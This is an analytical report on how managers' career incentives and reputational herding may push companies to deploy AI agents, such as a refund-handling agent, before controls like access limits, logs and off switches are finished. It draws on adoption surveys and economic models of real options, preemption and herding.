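# Managerial career pressure and the premature deployment of AI agents

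## AI agents, their controls and the managers who approve them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Companies now give agents access to payment systems, customer records and program code, sometimes before they can limit, monitor and undo what the agents do. One proposed cause is career pressure, the effect of a decision on the decision-maker's own job, pay, promotion and reputation. On this account, the managers who approve a launch benefit from moving early, even when their company would do better to wait. Two serious rival accounts are that early launches may be a sound response to competition, and that career pressure may more often make managers hold back.

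In an invented but ordinary case, the head of customer service at an online retailer has an agent that handles refund requests. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and, if the claim fits, instructs the payment system to send the money. It has done well in tests. The engineers want ten more weeks to finish building limits on which systems the agent can access and a log of what it does. The quarter ends in four weeks. The manager can deploy the agent now or wait for the engineers.

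An ordinary AI assistant is much easier to approve than an agent, because it only drafts a reply, which an employee reads before sending. IDC, a market-research firm that sells advice on the subject, writes in *Leading Through the Agentic Deployment Era* (2026) that people checked every output of the older tools, whereas a misconfigured agent "executes a bad decision, potentially at scale, before anyone notices".

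Deployment means giving an agent access to live systems, real data or customers, as opposed to testing it. A pilot is a limited trial whose failure cannot do much harm outside the trial. The retailer could run one by feeding the agent last month's requests without paying any refunds, or by letting it recommend refunds on fifty real requests a day while an employee makes each payment. If the agent pays every refund in one country for six weeks, the retailer has deployed it, even if this is called a pilot in the project plan.

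Some companies hold back agent capabilities they already know how to build. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering, and places their accounts on a six-level maturity scale. Everything in production was on the lower three levels. At four of the companies, practitioners described experimental capabilities that went further than anything they had put into production. The sample is small and covers only software engineering.

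### What the controls do

Controls are the measures that limit, record, check and reverse an agent's actions. Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day, and its agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and wrongly pays 3% of them, at an average of $60 each. Without controls, this error would cost the retailer $3,600 a day.

Access limits restrict what the agent can do. For example, its login to the payment system might allow refunds of up to $100, only to the card used for the order, and no changes to a customer's bank details. These limits would stop a $5,000 payment to a stranger, whatever the agent had concluded about the claim, but they would not catch the $60 mistakes.

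An approval step holds certain actions, such as every refund above $100 or a customer's third refund in a month, until a person agrees to them. Approval steps cost money because they bring back some of the labour the agent was meant to save. They also become less effective over time, because an employee who approves 400 refund requests a day will soon stop reading them.

The log records each request, the data the agent looked up and the action it took. In this example it is the most important control. An employee can use it to check fifty randomly chosen refund decisions each day. At an error rate of 3%, each day's sample has a 78% chance of containing at least one mistake, and over three days the chance is about 99%. If the employee recognises the mistake, the retailer loses roughly $10,800 before it finds the fault. Without a log, the first sign may be an odd total in the monthly accounts,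 by which time the retailer has lost $108,000 and nobody can tell which refunds were wrong.

The off switch cuts the agent's access at once, but someone must have the authority to use it, and the retailer must still have people who can answer 2,000 requests the next morning. The switch does not recover money already paid. To reverse refunds, staff have the unpleasant job of writing to customers to ask for the money back. When an action is hard to reverse, the retailer has to rely more on limits set beforehand.

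The share of companies that let agents act without an approval step is uncertain. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live software through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. In July the figure was 75%. The 19-point fall between two monthly waves may be partly due to differences in who answered.

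Smaller European firms look far more cautious. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized companies. Among those that use AI or automated management systems, 47% use them for customer service and client relations, the most common use, but only 2% fully automate decisions. A refund agent that pays out without human approval would be unusual in that group.

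### Who takes part in the decision

The head of customer service has more to gain or lose from the launch date than anyone else at the retailer. The savings go to her budget. Launching this quarter shortens her queues and gives her an achievement to cite when the company next decides promotions. If she waits and a competitor announces its own refund agent, she will have to explain the delay. If the launch goes badly, she will have to answer for approving it, unless she has changed jobs by then.

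The head of technology has to supply the agent and keep it running. A launch justifies last year's spending on AI, but the same office would have to answer for a data leak or an outage, so the head of technology may have a personal reason to launch or to wait. Security and legal staff have a clearer personal reason to ask for more time, because they get little credit for a launch that goes well and a good deal of blame for a breach they failed to foresee. How much this affects the launch depends on whether they can block it or only comment on it.

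The chief executive may never hear about the refund agent, but demands progress on AI in general and may already have promised it to investors. The board approves budgets, decides how much risk the company should carry and answers to the shareholders. Directors can lose their seats if the company has a scandal or falls behind.

IDC describes chief executives, board members and shareholders as "demanding AI results now", though it sells guidance to the people under that pressure and so has a reason to stress it. The same piece reflects two pressures on managers, to deploy quickly and to finish the controls. IDC calls waiting a strategic concession, but it also warns that the business and career risks are too high to leave governance and security until later.

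The shareholders will bear the gain or loss from the deployment, but they do not choose its date. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the shareholders, leaves a decision to an agent, here the manager, who knows more about the matter and has their own interests. The principal cannot fully observe or judge what the agent does. In this report, "agent" on its own means the AI system, and the person is called a manager.

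Suppose that launching now rather than in ten weeks will, on average, leave the retailer $60,000 worse off, and that $30,000 of the head of customer service's bonus depends on the agent being live by the end of the quarter. She then has a financial reason to launch now even though the company would do better to wait. She could launch early without being dishonest, because the evidence on a new system is always mixed and someone with $30,000 at stake is likely to read it generously. The board will later see a report that the agent launched on schedule and handles 40% of requests, but it will probably not see the state of the log.

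But the theory doesn't predict whether the manager will deploy an agent too early or too late. If the same manager had a fixed salary and a superior who punished every visible mistake, she might keep a good agent in testing for a year. That delay would cost the owners money for the same reason that premature deployment does.

### How far adoption has gone

The number of companies facing such a decision depends heavily on what one counts, and most of the good statistics cover all kinds of AI, not just agents.

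The most careful measure of AI adoption among the largest American companies is in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A language model read the paragraphs mentioning AI in the annual reports that 510 firms filed with the US securities regulator for 2016 to 2025. It scored each firm in each year from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means AI at production level with stated expectations of savings or revenue. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5% of firms. Technology companies account for two-thirds of the firms that scored 5, and none are banks.

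The law forbids materially false statements in these filings, which should limit exaggeration. The scores also match official survey data across industries fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. Yu and colleagues label the middle score of 3 "pilot", and 85% of banks fall there, but the score also covers much live use. The payments company Fiserv received a 3 for 2024 because it stated that it currently uses AI in customer service and fraud prevention, which is not a pilot by the definition given above. The 21% therefore counts only firms where AI is central enough to mention in connection with money, and the share with AI somewhere in live operations is higher.

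Official surveys include smaller firms and are more recent. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees over the six surveys up to the same date. Older American figures are much lower partly because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

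European shares are higher, partly because the surveys leave out the smallest firms. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, the share is 55%, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

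Much of this use is limited. In the ONS survey, only 10% of the British businesses using AI said they used it extensively. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three business functions or fewer.

Estimates of AI use are much higher in surveys of senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. The ONS attributes such gaps partly to the question, since an executive reports whether the firm uses any AI anywhere, and partly to the size of the firms in the sample.

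Figures for agents in particular are scarcer and vary more. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted between February and May 2025 for Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), found that 16% used some form of AI. Of those users, 7% had agents, or about 1% of all businesses. Agents have spread since then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in August 2026, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

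The highest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), which reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by Genpact, a business-services company, had agents in production. Only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently. McKinsey and Genpact both sell help with AI, and neither figure covers companies in general. By late 2026, at least a large minority of big companies probably had agents at work, mostly in a few places, so many of them still have most of their launch decisions to make.

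### The claim as a chain

Applied to the retailer, the claim about career pressure runs like this. The head of customer service expects to gain personally from a launch this quarter, so she launches this quarter. The access limits and the log are unfinished on the day. Wrong refunds pile up, or the company takes the agent offline. In general form:

career pressure → earlier launch → missing controls → harm or withdrawal

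Each causal link needs its own evidence. The claim that career pressure brings launches forward would be supported if managers with more personally at stake launched sooner than managers in the same market with less at stake. An early launch alone is weak evidence, because competition could also explain it. If customers were leaving for a rival that pays refunds in a minute, a sensible owner who ran the refund desk herself might also launch an agent this quarter.

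An agent can launch early and still have its controls in place. The retailer could have started building the log six months ago, or it could launch on time with an agent limited to refunds of $20 or less. Controls can also be missing from a late launch if the engineers never received the money to build them.

Missing controls do no damage until something goes wrong, and an agent without a log might run for a year without a serious error. Withdrawals are ambiguous evidence of a premature launch because companies also drop agents that cost too much or do the job badly. A launch is premature if waiting would have been worth more, judged on what people knew at the time, so even real harm does not show that a launch was premature.

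Career pressure could explain less as the chain gets longer. If each step led to the next half the time, only one in eight managers under career pressure would end up with a harmed customer or a withdrawn agent by this route.

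## When a deployment is premature

Whether a launch is premature depends on a comparison between two plans the company could have followed: launch now, or launch in T months, when the controls are ready. Launching now is worth more to the company than waiting by

T(b − pL) + K

Here b is the agent's monthly benefit, after running costs and everyday mistakes. The monthly chance of a serious incident without the controls is p, and L is what that incident would cost the company. K is the lasting advantage of being early, such as customers won for good or skills that staff learn sooner. The formula leaves out the risk that remains after the controls arrive because, for simplicity, it treats that risk as the same under both plans. If the total is negative, the launch is premature.

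Suppose a retailer larger than the one described earlier has a refund agent that would save $100,000 a month, but its engineers need six more months to finish the controls. Until then, there is a 4% chance each month that fraudsters will discover which wording makes the agent pay and drain the refund account over a long weekend, costing the retailer $5 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a month, twice the saving. Over six months, launching early is worth −$600,000 + K, so it is justified only if K exceeds $600,000. If the same fraud would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $80,000 a month, and launching early is worth $120,000 even if K is zero.

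Both launches are early because the controls are unfinished, but when K is zero, only the one with $5 million at risk is premature. The retailer could also launch a more limited agent, with refunds capped at $20. This agent might save only $30,000 a month, but a fraud might cost only $200,000. Launching it now would then be worth $132,000, although launching the full agent would be a mistake.

### What waiting is worth

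The formula assumes that the retailer will launch in six months whatever it learns before then. But the retailer might learn that it should not launch at all, and that possibility makes waiting more valuable. Economists call the ability to invest later a real option because it resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, the income from building now is worth $1,100, for a profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The firm loses a year's income by waiting, but it avoids owning a factory that sells $50 widgets,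 so it comes out $86 ahead. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost income would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

Waiting is valuable because some decisions cannot be reversed. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, use the example of a canal through the Everglades. A government can postpone the canal and still build it later, but it cannot restore the wetland after building it. Under assumptions they call surprisingly reasonable, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They note that waiting would have no such value if the investor could always recover the cost.

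Deploying an agent is easier to reverse than building a canal, but harder to reverse than a recoverable purchase. The retailer can switch the agent off in a minute, but it can't recover leaked customer data or the money it spent connecting the agent to its systems. The formula deducts this lost flexibility from K. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the retailer would drop the idea after six more months of evidence, and that by then an early launch would have used $500,000 it couldn't recover. The deduction is one-fifth of that amount, or $100,000.

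Rapid progress in AI can make the deduction larger. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy, run a pilot or wait while the technology improves. The best choice depends largely on how much of the improvement an installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. In one example, the firm expects the technology to become 80% better. If the installed system would capture only a fifth of that gain, a pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it would capture four-fifths, deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose these numbers for illustration. His model also leaves out managers' incentives, which he acknowledges could change the ranking.

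These arguments for delay assume that useful information arrives with time. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that some harms show up only in real use, so nothing is learned about them by waiting. He models a planner who decides for society over two periods. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 per period and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 300 per period. Full adoption loses 20 on average in the first period but reveals whether the damage occurs. The planner can then stop if it does and gain another 100 if it doesn't. The second period is therefore worth 60 on average, which makes the total expected gain 40 before discounting. If the planner cannot stop, the second period also loses 20 on average, and full adoption is not worthwhile.

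Gans contrasts this with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually as it learns about the dangers. In that paper's model, learning takes time but does not require use. Both kinds of learning, with and without use, are plausible for a refund agent. Researchers elsewhere will find weaknesses in agents whether or not this retailer launches, but the retailer will learn how its own customers phrase their complaints only when they use the agent.

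Gans's argument supports launching an agent without controls less than it might seem to, because it assumes a company that notices harm and can stop it. A retailer without a log may do neither in time. If the unfinished controls are the log and the off switch, the company loses much of the learning that would have justified the launch. A pilot can often provide some of that learning at a fraction of the risk.

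### What moving first is worth

K can also be large and positive, because a competitor may deploy first. In *On the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981), a firm that adopts before its rival can make substantial profits at the rival's expense, but it may pay less for the technology if it waits.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed how this trade-off can turn into a race, known as preemption. For example, two retailers might each most like to be the first to adopt in June. If one expects the other to move in June, it does better to move in May, so the other prefers April. Steg (2016) explains in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* that this continues back to a date so early, with the technology still so expensive, that being first is worth no more than being second. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed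 that both firms can hold off and adopt late if the gain from getting in first is small enough.

A retailer in such a race may be right to launch before its controls are ready, because its K includes what it would lose if the rival launched first. Yet both retailers might have been better off if both had waited.

Launching before competitors matters most in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it and customers find it hard to switch. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), uses this to explain why software companies released insecure products. He describes their attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets. The argument for launching early is weaker for a refund agent, since few shoppers choose a shop because others use its refund desk.

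Being early can also be a disadvantage. Fudenberg and Tirole's model leaves out the possibility that a product gets better while a firm waits. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, added this possibility. They found that when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm enters early with a poor product while the other keeps developing and eventually earns more. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list further benefits of entering late, including free-riding on the pioneer's investments and letting others resolve the uncertainty.

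The evidence on pioneers gives little reason to assume a large K. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes a 1993 study by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, who found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and that earlier researchers had overlooked many of them. In 2003, William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-term profits on average. Other researchers found that pioneers did better in markets where demand and technology changed slowly, but in AI both are changing quickly. These studies concern companies that opened new markets, so they apply only loosely to a retailer that automates its refund desk.

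### The manager, the company and society

The formula so far counts only the company's gains and losses. For society, L also includes the harm to outsiders. If the agent leaks bank details, customers lose money and spend weeks sorting out the fraud, and the company may compensate them for only part of that harm. Society's b and K differ too, because faster refunds benefit customers, and a customer taken from a competitor is a gain to the company but not necessarily to society.

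Companies seem to take less care when others bear the loss. Anderson compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer was wrong or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks in those countries grew careless until fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies are likely to under-invest in preventing harm to third parties, partly because diffuse harms, such as lower trust in online sources, are hard to attribute to any one company.

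*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers what a regulator should do about a firm that does not fully count such harm. The firm in the paper learns both from use and over time, and it cannot reverse its expansion. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the firm may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The paper adds that slower expansion allows time to build safeguards, which is the reason for waiting in the refund example.

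The manager can do the same calculation with her own figures. Suppose she gets a $30,000 bonus if the agent launches on time, and an incident would cost her $80,000 in lost pay and prospects. A 4% monthly risk gives a 22% chance of at least one incident over six months, so her expected loss is about $17,000 and her expected net gain from launching is about $13,000. She would probably be blamed less if managers at other companies had made the same mistake, and a different bonus would change her answer but not the company's.

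The table shows three cases in which the manager, the company and society disagree. In each, the agent saves $100,000 a month, the monthly risk is 4%, the controls take six months, and K is zero.

| Case | Manager | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident costs the company $5 million and outsiders nothing; the manager has a launch bonus | +$13,000 | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| An incident costs the company $2 million and outsiders $3 million; the manager has a launch bonus | +$13,000 | +$120,000 | −$600,000 |
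| An incident costs the company $2 million and outsiders nothing; the manager has no bonus | −$17,000 | +$120,000 | +$120,000 |

When an incident would cost the company $5 million, the manager launches against the company's interest, as the claim about career pressure predicts. When outsiders bear $3 million of the harm, the launch is bad for society but good for the company, and an owner with no career to protect would launch too. Better bonuses would not fix this problem, though liability rules might. Without a bonus, the manager holds back an agent that would benefit everyone else. From here on, "premature" alone means premature for the company.

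### Hard cases

If the retailer launches with $5 million at risk and no lasting advantage to gain, there is a 78% chance that nothing goes wrong. The company then ends up $600,000 ahead and the manager looks far-sighted, but the launch was still premature, because a company that kept making this bet would lose money. A promotion committee that judged only by results would reward almost four in five of the managers who made it.

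A careful decision can also end badly. If the potential loss is $2 million and the fraud happens in the third month, the launch fails but was not premature, because the expected total was positive when the manager decided. If the retailer had waited for all its controls and suffered a fraud anyway, the failure would not be evidence of bad timing.

A company may run a $40,000 pilot, discover that the agent cannot handle half of its returns policies and cancel the project. This is not a premature deployment, because the company never deployed the agent, and the pilot may have been money well spent. If there was a one-in-four chance of finding a fault that would save the company $600,000, the pilot's expected value was $150,000 before it began. In later work on projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck points out that some uncertainty goes away only as the work proceeds, so a company has to spend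 something to find out. Tewari's rule is that a pilot beats waiting when what the firm learns adds more to the value of its later decision than the pilot costs. A polished demonstration fails this test if the firm learns nothing from it that it can reuse.

The hardest case is a company that waits for its controls and loses its market to a faster competitor. If managers could see at the time a 5% chance of losing business worth $4 million, that adds $200,000 to K. With $5 million at risk, the total is still −$400,000, so the company was right to wait and had bad luck. If the chance was plainly 50%, K was $2 million, and waiting was as much a mistake as a premature launch.

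### When nobody knows the numbers

Managers do not know p, L or K when they decide, and they may never find out. This is a serious objection, but a manager only needs to know whether the total is above or below zero. With $5 million at risk and no lasting advantage, the early launch is premature if the monthly chance of an incident is above 2%. If test results and incidents at other companies put that chance at 3% to 6%, the launch is premature throughout the range. If the range is 1% to 4%, the total is between +$300,000 and −$600,000, and an observer should not call the launch premature with any confidence. The estimates have to include what the company could easily have found out. Otherwise, it could avoid the charge of launching prematurely by not testing.

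In Tewari's model, a wider spread of possible outcomes around the same average does not change the value of deploying immediately. It can only raise the value of waiting or running a pilot, because the firm can still decide not to deploy if it learns that the outcome would be bad. So when a manager says that nobody can know the risk, that is a reason to run a pilot first.

K is the easiest of the three to abuse. The finance department can check the savings, and insurers and lawyers can roughly price an incident, but a manager who wants to launch can always claim that being early is worth a lot. In the main example K has to exceed $600,000, so the manager should be able to name customers, data or skills that would be worth that much and that the company could not get six months later.

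Outsiders rarely see these estimates, so they can seldom tell whether a particular launch was premature. They have to compare managers who have more at stake with managers who have less.

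## Why managers copy each other against their own evidence

A manager can have a personal stake in a launch even when no bonus depends on it. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017) describes how a manager's current and possible future employers continually assess her ability. They can judge her by a decision to launch or by a decision to wait. Economists say that a manager has career concerns when she acts to influence what employers believe about her ability.

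In Bengt Holmström's standard model of career concerns, a manager's results each year are the sum of her ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they pay her according to how able they think she is. She can raise her future pay by working harder now, because a good year makes her look able. Employers allow for the effort they expect, so she does not fool them. But if she worked less than they expected, she would look less able than she is, so she has to keep up the effort. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics and finds that the results are qualitatively unchanged.

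In this model, career concerns are strongest when employers know little about the manager. Suppose employers learn as much about her ability from one year's results as they knew when she started. If her first year goes better than they expected, they raise their estimate of her ability by half of the surprise. After the second year they adjust it by a third of that year's surprise, and after the tenth by only an eleventh. Career concerns last longer if ability changes over time, because employers then never finish learning about it. AI agents may have made employers uncertain again about many experienced managers, since twenty years of running call centres is little evidence that someone can tell when an agent is ready.

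Holmström's own application of the idea to investment predicted that managers would be too cautious. The prediction that they copy each other comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally ignore what they know and imitate other managers, even though this is worse for society. This behavior is called reputational herding.

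### Two managers and a refund agent

Suppose the heads of customer service at two competing retailers are each deciding whether to deploy a similar refund agent, and neither has finished the controls. One manager decides first, and the other sees his decision before making her own.

In the model, each of the two managers may or may not be able, meaning good at judging whether an early launch will pay off. Nobody knows whether either manager is able, including the managers themselves. Each privately sees test results that count for or against launching now. After both have decided, everyone learns whether launching was right, and employers revise their opinions of the two managers. The managers care only about those opinions.

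Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to get the same evidence. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. Able managers can still be wrong, but they then make the same mistake. For example, able managers at the two retailers might run the same sensible tests and both miss a new type of fraud.

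Suppose half of all managers are able. An able manager's evidence is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always get the same evidence. The other managers' evidence is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Before anyone runs a test, launching now is as likely to be right as wrong.

The rival's manager gets good evidence and launches. The other manager's evidence is bad: in her tests, the agent paid several refunds it should have refused. If employers expect her to act on her own evidence, they will put the chance that she is able at one of these four figures:

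| Her decision | Launching proves right | Launching proves wrong | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She launches too | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| She waits | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The manager's reputation falls only slightly from its starting value of 0.50 if she launches and both retailers suffer, but it collapses if she waits and the rival's launch succeeds.

Counting cases shows why. Among 1,600 pairs of managers for whom launching is wrong, there are 260 in which both get favorable evidence and launch. In 80 of these, both managers are able and got the same misleading evidence. In another 40, only the second manager is able. So 120 of the 260 second managers, or 46%, are able. Among 1,600 pairs for whom launching is right, there are 300 in which the first manager launches and the second gets unfavorable evidence and waits. None of these pairs has two able managers, because two able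 managers would have agreed. Only 40 of the 300 second managers, or 13%, are able.

A manager gains little from disagreeing with her rival, even when she turns out to be right. If she waits and the rival's launch fails, the estimated probability that she is able rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, because a split between two managers is a sign that at least one of them is not able.

Her bad evidence cancels the good evidence she infers from the rival's launch, so the odds are even. Launching then gives her an average of 0.56 and waiting gives her 0.33, so she will launch. Employers who expected her to follow her own evidence were therefore wrong. Their expectation cannot be part of an equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct and nobody gains by acting differently.

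Once employers realise that she would have copied the rival whatever her tests showed, they learn nothing from her launch and their estimate stays at 0.50. If they would still take a decision to wait as a sign of bad evidence, waiting would lower their estimate to 0.33 on average. So she launches, although this no longer improves their opinion of her. As in Holmström's model, she fools nobody, but employers would think less of her if she stopped.

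### What the copying costs

Suppose that launching now rather than waiting for the controls gains a retailer $1 million if it is right and loses $1.4 million if it is wrong. The rival's manager has good evidence, which gives launching a 65% chance of being right. His launch is worth $160,000 on average, so it is a sensible decision. The manager at the other retailer has even odds, so her launch loses $200,000 on average. By the definition used in this report, her launch is premature and his is not, even though both retailers launch the same kind of agent with unfinished controls.

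When the rival launches, her own evidence is bad 37.5% of the time. If she launched only when her evidence was also good, her company would gain an average of $235,000 from each such opportunity. Because she copies the rival every time, it gains an average of only $160,000, and her tests cost money without affecting her decision.

The model leaves out any direct stake the manager has in the result. Moreno de Barreda notes that because the managers neither gain nor lose from the decision itself, the model even allows an equilibrium in which the second always does the opposite of the first. In practice a manager has some stake, but it may be too small to change her decision. Suppose she would be $300,000 better off over her career if employers were certain she was able than if they were certain she was not. A fall from 0.50 to 0.33 in the probability they assign to her being able then costs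 her $50,000. She would launch against her evidence unless she personally bore more than a quarter of her company's expected loss of $200,000.

Copying for reputation differs from an informational cascade, in which people copy because others' choices seem more informative than their own evidence. In this example, the rival's launch is exactly as informative as the manager's own tests, and an owner who ran the refund desk herself would wait.

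### Whether able managers must see the same evidence

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on able managers getting similar evidence. If such managers' signals were independent, they wrote, "our results concerning herd behavior fail to go through". This holds in the example. With independent evidence, a manager has a 0.62 probability of being able if her decision proves right and 0.29 if it proves wrong, whatever the other manager did. When launching and waiting are equally likely to prove right, both give her an expected probability of 0.45, so she has no reason to copy.

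Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that this holds only in a special case. In the refund example, launching must start out exactly as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose instead that everyone starts out thinking there is a 55% chance that launching is right. The rival's launch and the manager's own bad evidence cancel out, leaving her at 55%. Launching now gives her 0.47 on average and waiting gives her 0.43, so she copies the rival even though their evidence is independent, and her company loses $80,000 on average. She copies because she wants to make the choice that is more likely to prove right, whereas her company also cares how much it would lose if that choice proved wrong.

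The correction makes the theory apply more widely, since opinion about a new technology is seldom perfectly balanced, but it also weakens the motive. The gap between 0.47 and 0.43 is much smaller than the gap between 0.56 and 0.33, and a modest stake in the company's results might outweigh it. The motive is stronger when able managers see similar evidence, because a manager can then share the blame.

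Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that when managers know a good deal about their own ability, copying again depends on able managers seeing similar evidence. A manager may have private reasons to think she is more likely to be able than her employers believe. By their formula, with the numbers used here, she will stop copying once she puts that chance above 55% if evidence is independent, but only above 67% if able managers see the same thing. A manager who puts it at 60% would therefore follow her own tests if evidence is independent, but copy the rival if able managers see the same thing. Some weak managers will also contradict the rival just to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

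### Evidence from stock analysts

Stock analysts are easier to study than managers because anyone can compare their published forecasts with other analysts' forecasts and with what happened. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) uses awards to test how reputation affects copying. An analyst who wins an award suddenly gains reputation, while her skill presumably stays about the same. Yan compared the change in winners' copying after the award with the change among runners-up of similar ability. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups, such as a year in which all analysts found companies harder to predict.

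The winners herded less after their reputation rose. Yan's explanation is that a good reputation makes people more confident in their own information and protects them if they are wrong. *Consequences of Winning*, the dissertation in which Yan first tested the idea, attributes herding to the wish to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even when the analyst knows that following the others makes her less likely to be right.

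This is better evidence than the observation that analysts often agree, because analysts who read the same company accounts would agree anyway. It shows that reputation affects copying, but not how much of all copying is due to reputation. The dissertation also found that award winners were 30% to 40% more likely than non-winners to become entrepreneurs, which it attributes to confidence as well as reputation. Part of the fall in herding may therefore come from greater confidence rather than less fear of blame.

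*Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011), which describes work by the finance researchers Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim, notes that analysts at large brokerage firms are especially known for herding. This is surprising if a prestigious employer protects an analyst the way an award does. Yan's comparison is still the better guide to the effect of reputation, because analysts at large firms also differ from others in pay, in the companies they follow and in how much they could lose.

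Less copying doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compared analysts who came third in an industry ranking, the lowest rank that earns the all-star title, with those who narrowly missed the title. After the award, the third-placed analysts were more optimistic in their forecasts and recommendations. A manager whose reputation frees her from following her peers might also become too optimistic about her own AI agent.

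### Whether the model fits AI agents

In the model, everyone eventually learns whether launching was right, but boards that approve AI agents often don't. A premature launch can easily pass without an incident, and a retailer with no log may not notice the mistaken refunds. This strengthens the motive to copy, because employers who never learn the outcome can judge the manager only by whether she agreed with her rival. Agreement then gives her 0.60 and disagreement still gives her 0.33, again assuming that employers expect her to follow her own evidence. The same applies if the company decides on promotions before the results are in.

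It is less clear that boards infer a manager's ability from the decision to launch. A board might instead take a launch as a sign of energy or loyalty to the chief executive's strategy. The manager would then have a reason to launch even if no rival had done so, which is career pressure but not reputational herding. The model also applies only if employers know what managers elsewhere have chosen. This condition fits a chief executive or a head of technology, whose decisions appear in the press and whom recruiters compare with their counterparts. It fits the head of a refund desk less well, unless her superiors follow the rival's announcements closely.

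Able managers may well see similar evidence about agents, because many companies buy agents built on the same few AI models, and competent tests at different companies should reveal many of the same faults. But the motive to share blame exists only if able managers agree with each other more than other managers do. If every manager relies on the same consultant's report, their agreement doesn't show who is able, and being wrong together gives them no special protection.

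The model also sets in advance which manager decides first. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, call this assumption of the early herding models "unappealing" and instead let investors choose when to act. Their paper is about people who copy others for information, but the criticism applies here too. Managers can choose when to launch, and one who worries about being wrong alone has a good reason to let another company go first. Reputational herding can therefore explain why a second company launches soon after the first, before finishing its controls, but not why the first company launched early.

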